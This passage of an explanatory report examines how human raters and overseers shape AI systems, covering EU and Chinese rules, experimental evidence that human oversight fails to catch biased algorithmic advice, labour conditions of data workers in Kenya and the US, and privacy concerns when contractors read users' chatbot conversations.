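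European law already requires part of the documentation. *Article 53* of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to record how they trained and tested a model and the results of its evaluation, and to give this record to the authorities on request. Providers must also give information to companies that build products on these models, because, as *Recital 101* explains, those companies need to understand them. Unlike the rules on human oversight, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply.

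Annex XI of the Act requires the record to include the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimize for, and where the data came from and how the provider selected it. For RLHF, an honest statement of what the model optimizes would have to mention the reward model and the judgements behind it. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must document more, including any alignment and fine-tuning.

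The annex does not specifically require the raters' instructions, the time they had for each task or how often they checked facts. A regulator could argue that these details belong under design choices or the origin of the data, and should do so, because a statement that the provider "used human feedback" would reveal almost nothing. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this record unless the model poses systemic risk. Confidentiality rules also protect what the authorities receive, and the public gets only a summary of the training content. The record therefore makes the provider answerable to regulators, but Keller has no direct way to see it.

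China regulates the labelling work itself. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to write clear and workable labelling rules, train labellers, assess the quality of their work and check samples for accuracy. Technical guidance from February 2024 adds that labellers should have enough time for each task and that nobody should both label and review in the same task. These sensible rules address the haste that led raters to miss false answers in experiments. However, the interim measures also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". Well-trained labellers with plenty of time can enforce censorship consistently, so such rules improve the quality of ratings without ensuring that the ratings protect fundamental rights.

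An audit of ratings need not be expensive. An independent auditor could draw 400 comparisons at random, check every factual claim in both answers, and count how often the rater preferred the less accurate one. If that happened in 20% of the sample, the true share would probably be within about four percentage points of 20%. With ten claims per answer and a minute per claim, the audit would take 133 hours, or about $6,700 at the $50 an hour that one Project Lily contractor reported. Obscure claims would take longer to check, and the auditor would need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to obtain the data. But if the price is anywhere near this estimate, cost is not a good reason to leave unmeasured how often raters reward falsehoods.

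Checking for bias requires sensitive information, such as the ethnicity of the raters or of the people the answers describe. The Omnibus makes this somewhat easier by extending a legal basis for processing such data, previously limited to high-risk systems, to other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It is less clear whether the legal basis covers a survey of raters' own backgrounds, since the regulation's examples concern the people a system assesses.

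A representative group of raters would partly answer the complaint that a few dozen contractors decide what millions of people read, but the group's preferences could still conflict with fundamental rights. Those rights exist partly to protect people whom the majority would treat badly, and even a perfectly representative group has a majority. In ordinary RLHF, an answer that wrongs one person can still score highly because it is clear, friendly and useful to everyone else. A developer who wanted training to respect rights would have to reject some answers regardless of their scores, such as any that accuse a private individual of a crime without a source.

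## Evidence on human overseers, and the rights of raters and users

An overseer can protect Marta Keller, the fictional job applicant, only if they doubt the recruitment tool's false accusation. Experiments suggest that people who supervise automated advice often don't notice when it is bad.

### Policies that assume people can oversee

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight when governments use algorithms. He argues that these policies wrongly assume people can oversee algorithms effectively.

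He also argues that such policies can do harm by making a faulty or controversial algorithm seem acceptable without fixing it, and by helping agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the damage. For example, a benefits office's software might wrongly flag people for fraud, and a caseworker might approve each flag with two minutes per file and no means of checking it. The office could then say that a person decided, and the vendor could say that its product only gave advice.

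Green proposes regulating government algorithms mainly through institutional oversight rather than oversight by individuals. His argument is strongest where overseers rarely catch errors, and how often they catch them varies by task. In a policy brief, Walter (2023) draws the narrower conclusion that human overseers should be used only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

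Walter also complained that the draft AI Act ignored human error. The final text mentions automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) treats this as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. The Act relies on overseers being aware of the bias, but awareness may not be enough to correct it.

### An experiment in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested human oversight with professionals who knew that an AI system might discriminate. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which represented job performance. They also received some money and chose how much to give back, which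 represented repaying a loan.

The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. "Generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, while "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 received advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The researchers warned the generic-model group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

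The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model from discriminating. In an earlier conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not the system was biased. They were not obeying it blindly, since someone choosing between two applicants by tossing a coin would match the advice about half the time.

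The fair model reduced gender bias in people's choices but not nationality bias. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italians, and some participants overrode the fair model to follow their own preferences. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team that summarized the study, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

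Financial incentives may explain part of the result. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and the generic models were more accurate (about 92% against 85%, though the researchers did not check this on a separate test set). Some people may therefore have accepted discriminatory advice because they expected to earn more by doing so. But real employers also reward results, and participants in follow-up interviews said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

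### When overriding helps

Simple arithmetic shows how selective an overseer has to be. Let b be the share of recommendations that are bad, h the share of bad ones that the overseer overrides, and f the share of good ones that the overseer overrides. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a bad recommendation corrects an error and overriding a good one creates an error, so oversight reduces the number of errors only if

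$$b\,h > (1-b)\,f \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{h}{f} > \frac{1-b}{b}$$

If 10% of recommendations are bad, overriding helps on balance only if the overseer is more than nine times as likely to override a bad recommendation as a good one. An overseer who overrides both at the same rate helps only if more than half the recommendations are bad, and a system that bad should not be in use. The professionals in the experiment don't seem to have been nearly selective enough, although Gaudeul and colleagues compared whole systems, not individual good and bad recommendations.

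The condition changes if some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that following a bad recommendation does 20 times as much harm as wrongly overriding a good one. With 10% of recommendations bad, the required ratio falls from 9 to 0.45, so even an overseer with poor judgement does more good than harm by stopping the system. This is a good reason to have an emergency stop on a machine, but it doesn't apply to choosing between two job applicants, where a wrong override also harms someone.

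Human oversight has worked in some cases. An article in The Parliament Magazine mentions drivers who took over from self-driving cars in dangerous situations, child welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice, and ChatGPT users who spotted invented facts. In each case, the person probably had information that didn't come from the system. A driver can see the road, and a user who spots a false statement usually knows something about the subject.

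Explanations seem to help less. The same article describes an experiment its writers ran, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Walter cites a 2022 online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could neither identify nor improve incorrect recommendations.

Keller's overseer could check the accusation with her, but would need time and an employer who accepts the delay. Participants in the Joint Research Centre study asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. A rule such as "never reject anyone over an unverified accusation" would provide it.

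### How much of this applies to raters

An official usually starts with one recommendation, which is easier to accept than to dispute. A rater who compares two answers has no default to accept, so automation bias should matter less, unless the rater sees an AI suggestion first, as Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers did. Officials and raters both find it hard to recognize bad output. Both also face pressure from their employers, since raters have to apply a company's guide even where they disagree with it.

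An official who accepts a bad recommendation harms the person in that case, while a rater's mistake matters mainly when many other raters share it. If most raters favoured applicants of their own nationality, as the professionals did, the reward model would learn that preference.

The experiment also gives some support to correcting a system before anyone uses it, which is the purpose of RLHF. Leaving gender out of the model reduced gender bias in people's final choices, whereas letting people override the generic model did not prevent discrimination. However, Gaudeul and colleagues corrected the model by removing information from it, not by training it on ratings.

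### Labelling toxic text in Kenya

Supervision can also harm the people who do it. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, investigated work that the outsourcing firm Sama did for OpenAI from November 2021. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used their labels to train a filter that it later built into ChatGPT. Like preference rating, this work trained a program on people's judgements, but the workers did not compare a model's answers.

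Perrigo, a reporter for *TIME*, interviewed four of the workers and read hundreds of pages of documents, including payslips. Sama disputed several points.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

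By the workers' account, they had two to four minutes for each passage, some of which ran to well over 1,000 words. Sama's figure works out to almost eight minutes. All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading a graphic account of sexual abuse. The evidence on wages is strong because it includes payslips. Four interviews are enough to show that the work harmed people, but not to show how many other workers it affected.

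OpenAI contracted to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors' salaries. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited.

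Sama ended the contracts eight months early. This spared the workers further exposure, but most moved to lower-paid work without their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One worker said the group had told managers that the job helped them provide for their families. Shorter shifts, better counselling and higher pay would have served them better than losing the work.

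### Pay and time in the United States

Data workers in the United States also face poor conditions, not only those abroad. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 long interviews. AWU-CWA is the Alphabet Workers Union, a part of the Communications Workers of America for workers at Google's parent company and its suppliers. According to the Alphabet Workers Union (2025), contractors employ the data workers to help develop large technology companies' models.

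The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. At the median wage, someone with 29 paid hours and three unpaid ones effectively earns $13.59 an hour, or $11.76 with eight unpaid hours.

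More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. In addition, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. In the hedged-answer example, both problems would lower the share of raters who check facts.

A union and an advocacy group ran this survey, and dissatisfied workers may have been more willing to answer, so its percentages may not hold for the whole industry. Data work also includes many tasks besides comparing chatbot answers. One Project Lily contractor reported earning more than $50 an hour, over three times the median pay in the survey.

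US legislators also warned, in a letter quoted by UCLA Anderson Review, that low pay and constant surveillance of workers could make AI systems less accurate and more biased. Higher pay alone probably won't fix this if workers are paid per task, because they can then earn more by rushing, as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study may have done.

### What protection raters have

Article 31 of the EU Charter gives every worker the right to conditions that respect their health, safety and dignity. But the Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so it gives a labeller in Nairobi no direct claim against an American company.

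According to Columbia Journalism Review, an earlier investigation by Perrigo led to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a successful vote to form a union. The workers it covered moderated Facebook posts, but they also worked for Sama and read and watched similar material, so a Kenyan court ruling on an employer's duties to them could matter to people who label text for AI.

The EU's Directive on Platform Work could help some raters in the EU because it requires human oversight of the automated systems that manage people who work through digital platforms. A rater whose platform automatically closed their account for working suspiciously fast might benefit from that oversight. The directive doesn't set wages or limit exposure to disturbing text.

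Raters are still exposed to disturbing content. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who judge how well Microsoft's Copilot edits images. Internal documents show that they receive sexualized requests, some involving photographs of real women, and content that promotes anorexia. Their job is to say which edited image is better, not to flag such requests. One contractor complained of having to judge which model had produced the right bust size.

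The contractors' instructions are to trust their intuition and, when in doubt, go with their first impression. That may be reasonable advice for comparing the lighting in two photographs, but it gives them no reason to consider whether the woman in the picture agreed to have it edited.

### Strangers reading private conversations

Users supply much of the material that raters judge. According to Cox, most of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users probably don't realize that a person may read their conversations. Someone who works with the prompts agreed. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote confidential.

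By default, OpenAI uses conversations from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans to improve its models, but not conversations from Enterprise, Business and Education accounts. Users of the consumer plans can switch this off, but Cox reports that doing so doesn't protect their earlier conversations. The people with the least legal and technical support therefore have to find the setting themselves, while organizations that pay for business accounts are protected automatically.

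OpenAI says that contractors don't see usernames and that a program called Privacy Filter first removes details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. It acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifying information, particularly in short conversations. Suppose a user writes that she is the only midwife on a small island and is being treated for alcoholism. The text contains no name, but anyone from the island would know who she is. Some contractors also see a summary of earlier conversations, which can add clues, including where the user may live.

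Even a small failure rate would expose many people. If 300 contractors each read 40 conversations a day, and 1% of those conversations still identified someone after filtering, contractors would read 120 such conversations a day. These figures are invented, but OpenAI could get real ones by having auditors check a sample of filtered conversations.

Removing more detail would protect users better but make some ratings worse. A contractor can't judge advice about a medicine without knowing the patient's age and other illnesses, and those facts also make the patient easier to identify. Asking users for permission avoids much of this conflict. Anthropic told Cox that it uses human review only for users who have turned on a setting to help improve its models. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that the company says it removes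 account identifiers first, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Volunteers may ask about different things from other users, but developers can partly correct for this by choosing which conversations to rate.

### What users have to be told

When Cox asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats, the company did not answer directly. After he published the article, it pointed him to a page saying that humans may review content to "improve model performance".

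Constantin argues that the EU's Court of Justice settled the important legal question in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The court held that an organization must inform people before it passes on their data, even if the recipient can't identify them. OpenAI therefore couldn't avoid this duty by showing that its contractors didn't know who had written a prompt. But the judgment doesn't settle whether OpenAI's page was clear enough, or whether users were likely to find it.

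In July 2026, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ruled against Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* explains that one of the faults was a statement that user data "may be used to train and improve" the company's models. Readers could not tell from it whether training on their conversations had begun, and for European users it had not. If that statement was too vague, "improve model performance" might be too, since users can't tell from it that a contractor could read a whole conversation.

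Constantin also cites the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI as a precedent, but the fine no longer stands. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported in December 2024 that the Garante had found that OpenAI lacked an adequate legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data and had not properly informed people. The Tribunale di Roma's judgment (2026) lists further allegations, including a failure to report a data breach and a lack of age checks. The court annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on one procedural point, according to PPC Land, so the annulment does little to settle whether OpenAI's training was lawful. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written before the Character.AI decision, said this had been the only fine of its kind in Europe and that none now survived.

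Ireland's regulator, which supervises many large technology companies for the whole EU, relies more on negotiation. According to The Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026), the regulator dealt with about 180 AI products between 2021 and 2025, from companies including OpenAI and Microsoft. It made recommendations on 59% of the launches in 2024 and 2025, and 95% of launches went ahead without delay. The talks are usually voluntary, and the regulator doesn't certify products as lawful afterwards.

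After negotiation, several companies dropped plans to train models on private messages that AI agents could reach, the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026). The regulator considers such training unlawful, partly because people who wrote to the agent's user may not know about the agent. Their commitment doesn't cover contractors who read chatbot conversations, and no authority appears to have announced action over Project Lily or the Copilot reviews.

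The regulator's concern about third parties applies to those reviews too. A ChatGPT user may describe a friend's illness, and a Copilot user may upload a photograph of a colleague. Only the user can change a setting or stop using the chatbot. According to one of Cox's sources, contractors always see the faces in Copilot's photographs uncensored.
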